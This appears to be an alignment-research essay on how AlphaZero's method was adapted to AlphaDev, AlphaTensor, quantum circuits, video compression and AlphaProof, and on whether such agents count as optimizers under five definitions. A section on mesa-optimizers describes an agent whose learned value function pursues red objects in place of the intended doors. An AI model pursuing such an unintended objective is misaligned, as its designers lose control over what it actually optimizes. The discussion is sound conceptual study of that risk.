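The table compares AlphaDev's programs with the best human-written ones. The instruction counts come from agents rewarded for short programs, and the time savings come from agents rewarded for speed. VarInt is a routine that decodes whole numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's data format.

| Task | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
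| Sort 3 elements | 17 | 18 | |
| Sort 4 elements | 28 | 28 | |
| Sort 5 elements | 42 | 46 | |
| Sort up to 3 elements | 21 | 33 | 3.9% |
| Sort up to 4 elements | 37 | 66 | 5.3% |
| Sort up to 5 elements | 63 | 115 | 5.8% |
| VarInt decoding | 27 | 31 | 67% |

The savings for three elements come from a trick called the swap move. The usual routine first orders two of the values so that B ≤ C, and later computes the smallest of A, B and C. Since B is no larger than C, the smaller of A and B is enough, which saves one instruction. Another trick, the copy move, does something similar in a routine for eight elements. For lists of up to four elements, AlphaDev found a different plan. The human routine checks the length and calls a separate sorting routine for each length. AlphaDev's routine sorts the first three elements and then, if there is a fourth, runs a shorter routine that puts it in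 its place.

On a programming-contest problem, the agent's program had 29 instructions, compared with 13 for a human solution, but ran about 12% faster because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. Here too, a reward for short programs would have led the agent away from the faster program.

For sorting, the researchers could test every case that matters, so passing the tests proves that the routine is correct. The reward for VarInt used 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, so a program could pass on all of them and still fail on another.

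### Search methods that competed with AlphaDev

These routines can also be found without AlphaDev. Mankowitz and colleagues enumerated all the possibilities for sorting three elements and proved that a program needs at least 17 instructions, if it uses only the small set of instructions that the game allows. This meant accounting for about 10³² programs and took more than three days, even with shortcuts. Enumeration is impractical for four or more elements.

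They also built a rival that uses the same game without a learned network. This stochastic search starts from a program, makes random changes such as swapping two instructions, and usually keeps a change if it improves a score for correctness and length. The result depended on where it started:

- From an empty program, it did not find the best routines for lists of fixed length, and it found no working solution for lists of varying length.
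- From a nearly optimal human program, it matched AlphaDev on three, four and five elements and used less computation.
- For lists of varying length, it produced slower programs than AlphaDev even when it started from a nearly optimal one.

The rival random search examined up to 31 trillion programs and AlphaDev at most 12 million, but AlphaDev used much more computation on each one because a neural network evaluated it. The random search could not score programs by their measured running time because it would have had to time every one. Learning therefore helped most when measuring speed took a lot of computation and no good program existed to start from. When people already had an almost perfect routine, random edits did as well with less computation.

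### Adoption in the C++ library

The C++ standard library of LLVM, a widely used compiler project, adopted AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five elements. These were the first changes to that part of the library in over a decade. Engineers translated the assembly programs into C++ by hand, and for five elements they chose a 43-instruction version over the shortest one, because it gave a faster program in C++. The supplement to the paper gives timings on three kinds of processor and three types of number:

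| List length | Change in running time |
|---|---|
| 3 elements | 49% to 67% less |
| 4 elements | 57% to 75% less |
| 5 elements | 59% to 79% less |
| 262,144 elements | From 2.8% less to 1.2% more |

The gains for long lists are small because the library spends most of its time on other steps. One combination of processor and number type became slightly slower.

AlphaDev's new tricks probably explain only a small part of the gains for short lists. Its program for four elements is no shorter than the best human one, yet the library's four-element routine sped up about as much as the other two. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the swap move and the lack of branches in the new code, but the best human routines also had no branches. Putting those human routines in the library would probably have produced most of the improvement.

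### The reused and redesigned parts

DeepMind trained each system from scratch for its own problem, so nothing learned from chess or Go carried over. What carried over was the method and much of its code:

| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Reused from AlphaZero | Tree search with a policy prior and value function, and learning from finished games | The same, with most of AlphaZero's settings |
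| Game that people designed | Subtract pieces from a tensor until it is zero | Add instructions until the program sorts correctly |
| Restrictions on moves | Only whole numbers from −2 to 2 | No illegal or equivalent instructions, and memory read in a fixed order |
| Extra training material | Random tensors with known solutions | None for the main results |
| Length of training | About a week | At most two days |

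Mankowitz and colleagues changed more of the method for lists of six, seven and eight elements. They replaced AlphaZero with MuZero, mainly because a learned model ran faster than the real simulation. They also changed the network and gave the agent correct but imperfect programs to learn from. Testing had become a problem too, since seven elements required checking 47,293 lists. They proved that lists containing only zeros and ones are enough, which cut the number to 128. This version saved three, two and one instructions, respectively, over the best human routines.

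In a last experiment, Fawzi and colleagues had to make many changes to AlphaTensor to apply it even to a closely related problem. They used it to find the border rank of a tensor, which is the smallest number of pieces that can approximate the tensor as closely as desired, even if they never match it exactly. They changed the set of numbers allowed in a move, the forbidden moves, the end of the game, the reward, the form of the network's input, and the way they generated synthetic examples and new bases. AlphaTensor then found the correct border rank for three small tensors, but mathematicians already knew all three answers.

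## What has to be rebuilt for each further problem?

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev applied AlphaZero's method to problems far from board games, and a closer problem might need less rebuilding. Researchers have also applied AlphaZero's and MuZero's methods to chess with altered rules, other board games, video compression, quantum circuits and mathematical proofs, and the amount of rebuilding varied widely.

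### Chess with altered rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues studied how nine rule changes would affect chess. In one version nobody may castle, in another pawns can move sideways, and in another a player who forces stalemate wins instead of drawing. The researchers edited the rules in the simulator and kept the same training settings for every version, but they trained a new AlphaZero from scratch for each one. Each run used a million training steps of 4,096 positions, with 800 simulations per move in self-play.

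The stalemate version changes only how the program scores finished games, which is the smallest edit to AlphaZero discussed earlier. Tomašev and colleagues did not test a network trained on ordinary chess under the new rule, so nobody knows how much strength it would have kept. Other rule changes shift the balance of the whole game. In "torpedo" chess, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, White scored 56.8% in self-play at one second per move, compared with 51.8% in classical chess. On AlphaZero's scale, that makes the starting position worth about 0.14 instead of 0.04, so a value function learned from classical chess would be wrong from the first move.

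The researchers could not formally measure the new programs' strength because they had no other programs to compare them with. They relied partly on the judgment of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. They thought it reasonable to assume that the programs were about equally strong, but acknowledged that some might have gained from further tuning.

### Old weights in new board games

Soemers and colleagues tried to reuse the trained weights as well as the method. Their networks apply the same local calculation everywhere on the board, so one network can play on boards of different sizes. To move a network to another game, they matched inputs with the same meaning, such as the map of the first player's pieces, and copied the weights attached to them. They trained each network for 20 hours on eight graphics processors, then played each transferred network against one trained directly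 on the new game.

Without further training, the results depended on what had changed:

- Networks that moved from a small board to a larger one often won more than half of their games, and sometimes all of them. Games on small boards are faster to compute, so these networks had done more training in their 20 hours.
- Networks that moved from a large board to a smaller one usually won less than half, but often still won some games.
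- After a change in the board's shape or the victory condition, only a few networks won much more than 0%.
- Between different games, most networks won almost nothing. The main exception was a network trained on Minishogi, a small form of shogi, which won 97% of its games at full shogi.

The researchers then trained the transferred networks for another 20 hours on the new game. Many ended up stronger than networks that started from random weights, and many others were about equal. In a few cases the transferred weights did lasting harm. Networks first trained on Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, often lost most of their games at ordinary Hex even after the extra training. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the two connection rules may be too different. The value function may also have been a problem, because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible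 in Hex.

### Video compression as a contest against past results

A video encoder has to decide how finely to store each frame. Finer storage looks better but uses more bits, and the total is limited, so bits used on a quiet scene are not available for a fast one later. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to make this choice for VP9, a widely used video format, in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*. The agent picks one of 256 settings for each frame to get the highest picture quality within a target bitrate (bits per second).

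This objective is hard to express as a reward because it combines a quantity to maximise with a limit. The usual approach subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit, but the right penalty size differs between videos and targets. When the researchers tried this, the agent was difficult to tune, and its videos needed far more bits than the standard encoder's for the same quality.

They used a win-or-loss reward instead. For every combination of video and target, the program keeps a running average of the agent's past results, and a new attempt earns +1 if it beats that average and −1 if it doesn't. If either the attempt or the average exceeds the limit, the smaller excess wins. Otherwise the better picture wins. For a target of 512 kilobits per second, this gives:

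| Past average | New attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kilobits, quality 36.0 | 510 kilobits, quality 36.4 | +1 |
| 500 kilobits, quality 36.0 | 530 kilobits, quality 38.0 | −1 |
| 540 kilobits, quality 37.0 | 525 kilobits, quality 35.0 | +1 |

As the agent improves, the average rises, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength, much as in self-play.

On 3,062 test clips, the agent used 4.72% fewer bits than the standard encoder for the same quality. A variant that was also rewarded for saving bits used 6.28% fewer. The first agent exceeded the target bitrate on 20% of the tests, compared with 64% for the standard encoder. These savings are for the quality measure used in training, which compares the pixels of the compressed video with the original. On VMAF, a measure of perceived quality, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%. The agent receives the target bitrate as an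 input, so a user can change it without retraining, but Mandhane and colleagues leave training on VMAF to future work.

The version of MuZero for video compression kept the search and the three network functions but needed new layers to read the statistics of a whole video. Its network was also trained to predict picture quality and the number of bits used, which proved crucial for learning the model. Training took 15 hours on six TPUs, plus 3,000 processor cores for encoding videos. The finished agent picks the setting with the highest prior without searching, because search would take too long during encoding. It therefore can't be given a new objective by redirecting its search.

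### The tensor game for quantum circuits

Quantum computers run circuits made of basic operations called gates, which act on qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. When the computer has to correct errors, one of these gates, the T gate, takes about a hundred times as many resources as a common two-qubit gate, so designers try to use as few T gates as possible. Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) adapted AlphaTensor to this problem in *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* and called the result AlphaTensor-Quantum.

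In this game, an N×N×N grid of zeros and ones represents a circuit with N qubits. Each move chooses a list u of N zeros and ones, which corresponds to one T gate, and subtracts u ⊗ u ⊗ u from the grid, modulo 2. Clearing the grid in R moves gives an equivalent circuit with R T gates. AlphaTensor chose three lists per move and this game needs only one, so for 30 qubits there are about 10⁹ possible moves instead of 10²⁷.

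The reward is still −1 per move, except when a move completes a gadget. A gadget is a construction that replaces certain groups of T gates, using fewer T gates and some spare qubits. One gadget does the work of seven T gates but counts as two. When the last seven moves match its pattern, the program returns +4 for the seventh move instead of −1, so the group scores −6 + 4 = −2.

The new reward led to very different circuits. For the benchmark circuit QCLA-Com₇, the best earlier method and an agent trained without the gadget reward both produced versions with 59 T gates. With gadgets applied, the original circuit needed the equivalent of 58. The agent trained with the gadget reward found a version that needed 24. For adding binary numbers, the agent started from older circuits and matched a construction that human researchers published more than a decade after them.

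The agent got information about gadgets from its training data as well as from the reward, although Ruiz and colleagues say it came only through the reward. They generated 5 million synthetic examples and put at least one gadget pattern into about 90% of them. For circuits that multiply in finite fields, they also changed the game so that it completed the larger gadget automatically after three suitable moves. The results therefore don't show that changing the reward alone would have been enough.

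The researchers also designed a new network, which ran about four times as fast as AlphaTensor's on a grid of size 30. Each family of circuits had its own training run, with an average of 3,600 TPUs playing games. Training on the addition circuits took about eight hours. Circuits with more than 60 qubits had to be split into parts, and the agent sometimes did much worse on these than older methods. On one such circuit, it needed 152 T gates without gadgets, compared with 44 for the best earlier method.

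### AlphaProof and training on variants of one problem

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, which searches for mathematical proofs in Lean. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A position consists of what has been proved and what remains to be proved. A move is a tactic, a short instruction that advances the proof, and each tactic has a reward of −1. Some tactics split a proof into parts that must all succeed, and the position's value is then the value of the part that needs the most tactics. If the parts need three and eight tactics, the position is worth −8, which encourages the agent to split problems evenly.

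AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It first learned to predict code and mathematical text, and then to imitate steps from human-written Lean proofs. For the main training, a language model translated about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. Bad translations did no harm, since AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days.

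When a new problem is too hard, AlphaProof can search for longer or train again. To train again, it uses a generator to produce many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions. The agent repeats its training loop on these variants, starting from its existing weights, and Lean checks each proof it finds. The table shows the share of problems solved in two sets of past competition problems, one from the International Mathematical Olympiad (without geometry) and one from the undergraduate Putnam competition.

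| Method and average computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues say that this training often solves problems that a larger search alone cannot. The table is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the training used 50 TPU-days, a hundred times as much computation as the 12 TPU-hours used for search. Search gained about four percentage points for every tenfold increase in computation. If those gains had continued, search would have come within about three points of all four results for training on variants, but they might have leveled off instead.

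At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after training for two to three days on variants of each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

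Training on variants is a form of retargeting in which the agent learns at the time of use. The heuristic for the new goal, which Shah had asked about, comes from a training run that starts after the goal is known and adapts the policy prior and value function to a single problem. The rules, reward and search stay the same. Because the agent starts from a strong network, the run takes only 50 TPU-days, 1/1,600 of the main training, but little of this extra training may carry over to an unrelated problem.

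The goals are also closely related. Every problem has the same reward, and the statement to prove is the starting position, like the target tensor in AlphaTensor. Disproving a statement means proving its negation, which is another starting position. A different kind of goal, such as a proof that students find easy to follow, would need a new reward that Lean could not compute. The method also needs a supply of useful variants of the problem and an automatic way to check the answers.

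### The parts kept and rebuilt

The table compares each case with the system its developers started from, which was MuZero for video compression, AlphaTensor for quantum circuits and AlphaZero for the others. The last row instead compares AlphaProof's training on one problem with AlphaProof itself. For computation, "rebuilt" means the developers needed a new training run. All the agents learned with a tree search guided by a policy prior and a value function.

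| Case | Rules or simulator | Reward | Network design | Training data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with altered rules | Rebuilt, with small edits | Kept, except for stalemate | Kept | Rebuilt | Rebuilt: a million training steps per version |
| Transfer between board games | Rebuilt | Kept | Kept, with many of the weights | Kept in the best cases, otherwise rebuilt | Kept in the best cases, otherwise rebuilt: 20 hours on 8 graphics processors |
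| Video compression | Rebuilt | Rebuilt | Partly rebuilt | Rebuilt: 20,000 videos | Rebuilt: 15 hours on 6 TPUs and 3,000 processor cores |
| Quantum circuits | Partly rebuilt | Partly rebuilt | Rebuilt | Rebuilt: 5 million synthetic examples and new games | Rebuilt: about 3,600 TPUs per family of circuits |
| AlphaProof, main training | Rebuilt | Rebuilt | Rebuilt | Rebuilt: 80 million formal statements | Rebuilt: 80,000 TPU-days |
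| AlphaProof, one hard problem | Kept | Kept | Kept, with the weights as a starting point | Rebuilt: variants of the problem | Rebuilt: 50 to 500 TPU-days |

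## Are AlphaZero and MuZero optimizers, and by which definition?

AlphaZero's training method can produce agents for many objectives, but each finished agent mostly serves the objective it was trained on. Whether these agents are optimizers depends on the definition, and alignment researchers don't agree on one. *Defining optimization*, a page on the research group Dovetail's wiki, notes that people tend to think they know optimization when they see it but have struggled to define it exactly. Five definitions are precise enough to apply to AlphaZero and MuZero, and they lead to different answers.

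### Five definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or similar for those that score high on an objective function that the system represents explicitly. Behavior alone doesn't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it isn't an optimizer, although the person who searched through possible designs for it was. Planning algorithms are optimizers because they search through plans, and so are the learning algorithms that train neural networks, because they search through possible weights.

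In an essay for Conjecture, Beren Millidge distinguishes direct optimizers, which search for the best answer when given a problem, from amortized optimizers, which apply a function they learned earlier. Millidge expects the two to behave differently in unfamiliar situations. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior, while an amortized one can only do what its learned function generalizes to.

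*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) defines a general-purpose search as one that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It doesn't have to handle every possible problem, and it can use any method. A person planning a trip to the grocery store, for example, might look for a free slot in the calendar and then pick a shop, without ever comparing complete plans. Wentworth's retargeting strategy needs this kind of search, and the property he cares about most is that somebody can retarget it by giving it a different goal.

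In 2020 Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, even if something disturbs it on the way. He called the larger set the basin of attraction, as in the mathematics of dynamical systems. A program that finds √2 by gradient descent qualifies, because it still converges on √2 if someone overwrites its current estimate. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't qualify, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest. Flint's definition applies to a whole physical system, so for AlphaZero it covers the program, the board and the opponent.

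Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, measured optimization by its results in *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure needs an order of preference over outcomes and a way to count them. The optimization power of a process, in bits, is then

log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number ranked at least as high as the one achieved)

A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has a power of about 20 bits. In the earlier three-move example, B is the best move, so choosing it scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Choosing A, the move with the highest prior, scores log₂ (3/2), or 0.58 bits, because two of the three moves, A and B, are at least as good as A. By this measure the search adds exactly one bit.

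Yudkowsky also suggests that it is useful to describe something as optimizing when predicting from its goals is easier than predicting from its exact state and actions. For example, someone playing against Deep Blue can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

### Verdicts on five cases

The table applies the definitions to the complete agent and to four related systems. KataGo is an example of an agent conditioned on its objective, since it takes the komi and the rules as inputs.

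| Case | Internal search (Hubinger) | Direct optimization (Millidge) | General-purpose search (Wentworth) | Optimizing system (Flint) | Optimization power (Yudkowsky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | Yes | Partly: direct search over amortized scores | No: only one goal | Yes, against opponents it can beat | High |
| Raw network | Unproven | No: amortized | No | Yes, against weaker opponents | Lower, but can still be high |
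| Search with an untrained network | Yes | Yes | AlphaZero: only with enormous computation. MuZero: no | AlphaZero: only near the end of a game. MuZero: no | Low |
| Agent conditioned on its objective | Yes | Partly | Within its family of objectives | Yes, towards a target that the user picks | High for each objective in the family |
| Whole training loop | Yes: a search for weights with a low loss | Yes, when it looks for weights, though its product is amortized | Nearly, with human help | Usually | High |

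The verdicts differ because the definitions require different evidence. Hubinger's and Millidge's require knowing what computation the system runs, Flint's and Yudkowsky's require only a record of what happens, and Wentworth's requires an experiment in which someone gives the system a new goal.

AlphaZero meets Hubinger's definition fairly easily. Its search examines lines of play and favors those with a high estimated value (Q), and the program contains both the rule that scores finished games and the value function that scores other positions. Hubinger and colleagues' treatment of TreeQN supports this reading. They describe TreeQN, an agent that estimates the value of its actions by running a tree search over learned hidden states, as an optimizer by design. MuZero also searches over learned hidden states, so it should count too.

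Whether AlphaZero is an optimizer under Flint's definition depends on which target set the observer chooses. AlphaZero won 155 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six, so the games tended toward "AlphaZero has not lost" but not toward "AlphaZero has won". The search also recovers from some disturbances to its own computation, much as the √2 program does. Suppose a move has 10 visits and an average value of 0, and a programmer overwrites the average with 1. If the next 90 simulations through that move all return 0, the average falls to 0.1.

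The definitions differ most on the raw network, which plays without search. In a position where only one of 35 legal moves keeps a win, playing that move counts as log₂ 35, or 5.1 bits, of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure, whether the choice came from a long search or one network evaluation. The raw network also adapts to disturbances, as Flint's definition requires, because it chooses each move from the current position. Under both definitions it is therefore a weaker version of the complete agent, but under Millidge's it is a different kind of system.

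Yudkowsky also suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. This measure could favor the raw network over the complete agent, because if both find the only winning move, the network needs one evaluation and the agent needs hundreds. A commenter on *Optimization* noted that without a correction for resources, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

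A system can meet Hubinger's definition of an optimizer with little competence, as AlphaZero's search with an untrained network shows. Suppose the network gives each of 35 legal moves equal probability and every position a value of 0. The first 35 simulations each try a different move, so they find any checkmate in one move, and the search then concentrates on it. A checkmate in two moves takes three plies, so 800 simulations would usually miss it among about 43,000 possible lines.

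An untrained MuZero cannot do even this, because its search has no rules for finished games. It would maximize the output of random weights, using a model that predicts nothing about the game. Yet it has all the parts that Hubinger's definition requires, so it is an optimizer, although it doesn't optimize anything its designers care about.

Wentworth's definition requires an optimizer to accept a "fairly broad" range of goals, and it is unclear how broad that range must be for an agent conditioned on its objective. KataGo accepts many komi values but no goal outside Go scoring. AlphaZero accepts any starting position but has only one goal, whereas a navigation method such as A* accepts any start and any destination. AlphaProof comes closer to the definition than Go or chess programs do, because it takes any statement written in Lean and tries to prove it.

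Wentworth's definition doesn't require a search in the ordinary sense. A conditioned network that turned a wide range of goals into good plans in a single evaluation would satisfy it. A commenter on Wentworth's post raised a similar problem, using the example of matrix inversion, which solves a whole class of equations by formula. The commenter proposed reserving "search" for methods that evaluate candidate solutions. Wentworth wanted the word to bring to mind algorithms like MCTS and A*, so he probably didn't mean to include a conditioned raw network.

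The training loop is an optimizer under Hubinger's definition because gradient descent searches for weights that reduce the loss. But AlphaZero's loss measures prediction errors, and AlphaZero dropped the test games that AlphaGo Zero used to compare the strength of its networks. The loop still produces the strong players its designers wanted, even though playing strength is not the objective in its code.

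Flint's definition fits the training loop when different random starting weights lead to similarly strong agents. This happens often but not always. For example, MuZero failed on Cart Pole in some of de Vries and colleagues' runs.

### Why hand-written search is not a learned optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues focus mainly on optimizers that nobody designed. They call the training process the base optimizer and the criterion it uses the base objective. If the base optimizer produces a model that itself runs an optimization algorithm, that model is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective. Programmers don't choose the mesa-objective, so it may differ from the base objective even if the model does well in training.

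AlphaZero as a whole is not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote its tree search and gradient descent produced only the network that the search uses. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction for TreeQN, whose search was also written by its designers, but add that an ordinary network with enough capacity might learn a similar algorithm by itself. The remaining question is whether AlphaZero's network learned a search of its own during training.

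Millidge thought this difficult for the networks of 2022, because a tree search needs repeated steps and branching, and these networks run once through a fixed sequence of layers. Jenner and colleagues later found look-ahead in Leela's network, which weakens this argument. But their finding doesn't show that the network compares options against an objective, which a mesa-optimizer has to do.

An agent with a hand-written search can still pursue the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this risk with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. When the doors are blue, it might go to other red objects instead. Suppose the agent had AlphaZero's design, with a hand-written search and a learned value function. The value function could still have learned to rate red objects highly, and the search would then find efficient routes to them. Even though the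 programmers wrote the search, they would still have to find out what the value function rates highly.

The exchange between Turner and Gwern was hard to settle by reading the code because AlphaZero combines a designed search with a partly learned objective, and Hubinger's vocabulary has no separate term for that kind of agent.

### When the network does nearly all the work

If explicit search is enough to make a system an optimizer, two agents can behave almost identically even though only one counts as an optimizer. Hamrick and colleagues' Minipacman agent did nearly as well with no simulations as with ten. It meets Hubinger's definition when it runs ten simulations, but without them it does so only if its network contains a search of its own, which nobody has shown.

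Rohin Shah made a related point in the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the quality of the plan it chooses depends mostly on how it generates those plans. To illustrate, suppose a generator proposes plans independently, their quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the agent can rate them perfectly. On average, the best of ten plans is 1.54σ better than a typical one, and the best of a million is about 4.9σ better, so comparing 100,000 times as many plans gains about 3.3σ. Improving the generator's average plan by 3.3σ would give the same gain with only ten plans.

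AlphaZero's search does better than this calculation suggests because each simulation uses the results of earlier ones to decide where to look, instead of drawing a plan independently. Still, the policy prior determines which moves the search considers early on. The rules of the game also help, because a chess move is already a meaningful step, whereas a robot that plans individual motor commands has to work out what a meaningful step is.

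One could reply that Hubinger's definition is about what a system would do in new situations, where search might matter even if it adds little in familiar ones. The evidence is mixed. In Hamrick and colleagues' unfamiliar mazes, search helped with a perfect simulator but eventually hurt performance with the learned model. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

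A better answer is to separate the presence of a search from the amount of optimization it does. One way to measure that amount is to compare the final move probabilities π with the prior P:

D = Σ_a π(a) · log₂ (π(a) / P(a))

D is zero when the search leaves the prior unchanged. In the three-move example, D is 0.37 bits after ten simulations and about 1.2 bits after 800. In the earlier case, where the prior gave 99.9% to one move and 800 simulations never tried the other, the search ran in full but had no effect on the choice, and D is practically zero.

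D measures how much the search changes the choice, not whether it improves it, so a search misled by its value function can have a large D. To see whether the change helps, researchers need an ablation like the one that showed a gap of 2,130 Elo points between AlphaGo Zero's raw network and the complete program. They can also convert that gap into bits by using the raw network's play as the baseline in Yudkowsky's measure. By the Elo formula, the raw network would beat the complete program about once in 200,000 games. If a copy of the complete program played in the raw network's place and won, the win would therefore be worth about 17.6 bits, assuming the formula holds over such a large gap.

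An agent with an explicit search is an optimizer by Hubinger's definition, even if its network accounts for nearly all of its performance. But that classification alone doesn't help much in predicting how the agent will behave.

### Must an optimizer be retargetable?

Some alignment researchers treat retargetability as part of what makes a system an optimizer. If it were a strict requirement, neither AlphaZero nor Stockfish would qualify. Both play chess better than any human by comparing possible moves, so the requirement would exclude some of the clearest examples of optimizers.

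One could instead call the training loop the optimizer. Given a game's rules and a reward, it produces a strong player, and it can do this for many games. Tomašev and colleagues used it with the same settings for nine versions of chess. But the loop needed far more help on problems less like board games. AlphaTensor, which applied it to matrix multiplication, needed synthetic examples. DeepMind's researchers provided this help, so they were part of the system that was retargeted from board games to matrix multiplication.

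The training loop and the agent it produces can both be optimizers. *Measuring Optimization Power* makes this point about Deep Blue, whose programmers optimized once, while the program had to optimize anew in each game. Similarly, AlphaZero's training loop spends about nine hours searching for good chess weights, and the finished agent then spends a fraction of a second or more searching for each move.

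Wentworth's wording allows for such specialists, since he contrasts a retargetable general-purpose search with a "hardcoded optimizer", which implies that an optimizer can have a fixed goal. He expects training to favor the retargetable kind because searches often solve subproblems. For example, to plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a path-finder first looks for routes to places in between, so it needs to accept different destinations. AlphaZero's search also solves subproblems, since every position in its tree is a smaller chess problem, but they all have the same goal, so the search never needs to accept a new one.

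Flint says optimizing systems vary in their robustness to disturbance, their duality (how clearly the optimizer can be separated from what it acts on), and their retargetability. Retargetability is whether a tiny physical change could give the system a new target while leaving it just as effective. For a robot that moves a vase, changing a few memory registers might be enough. No such change exists for a ball rolling into a valley. A tree lies in between, because somebody who wanted differently shaped leaves would have to edit the DNA in every cell.

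AlphaZero is more like the tree than the robot, because the effects of its old objective are spread over the network's weights.

### Competence kept per unit of retraining

Retargetability can therefore be a matter of degree, measured by how much competence an agent keeps for a given amount of retraining. For a new objective, let S(c) be the agent's score after retraining that costs c. Let S₀ be the score of an untrained agent and S* the score of an agent trained from scratch for the new objective at full cost. The share of competence kept is

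K(c) = (S(c) − S₀) / (S* − S₀)

A fully retargetable agent has K = 1 at c = 0. An agent that has to relearn from scratch has K near 0 until c approaches what full training requires. K can also be negative, if what the agent learned earlier makes it perform worse than an untrained one.

Anand and colleagues' robot-arm experiments give a rough example. The MuZero agent trained on ten tasks succeeded in 26.5% of attempts at new tasks before further training, and in 94.1% after 10 million more steps, a fifth of its original training. If an untrained agent scores close to zero and the agent's 97.6% on its original tasks stands in for S*, then K rises from about 0.27 to 0.96. KataGo should have a K close to 1 without further training for any komi well inside its training range. Soemers and colleagues' networks mostly had a K near 0 when moved to games with a different victory condition without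 further training.

On this scale, K is zero for search with an untrained network, because S(0) equals S₀. The search looks perfectly retargetable because it can use any rule for finished games, but it has no learned competence to keep.

The measure also covers specialized systems. A commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* described a range from fully specialized to fully general algorithms, and expected training to push systems towards the specialized end because specialized heuristics multiply a search's speed. He compared sorting a list by random shuffling with sorting it by quicksort, which exploits the structure of the problem. Another participant replied that an AI with general abilities must, by definition, be able to handle many tasks outside its training. Both can be right, since a system may have a K well above zero for many objectives and still do much better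 on the ones it trained for.

One weakness of K is that it depends on the choice of new objective. An agent could score near 1 for "win by more points" and near 0 for "lose", so any overall figure needs an agreed set of objectives and a weight for each. K also depends on whether one counts training steps, games or chip-hours, which can rank the same two agents differently. None of these measures includes the researchers' work, which was considerable for AlphaTensor.
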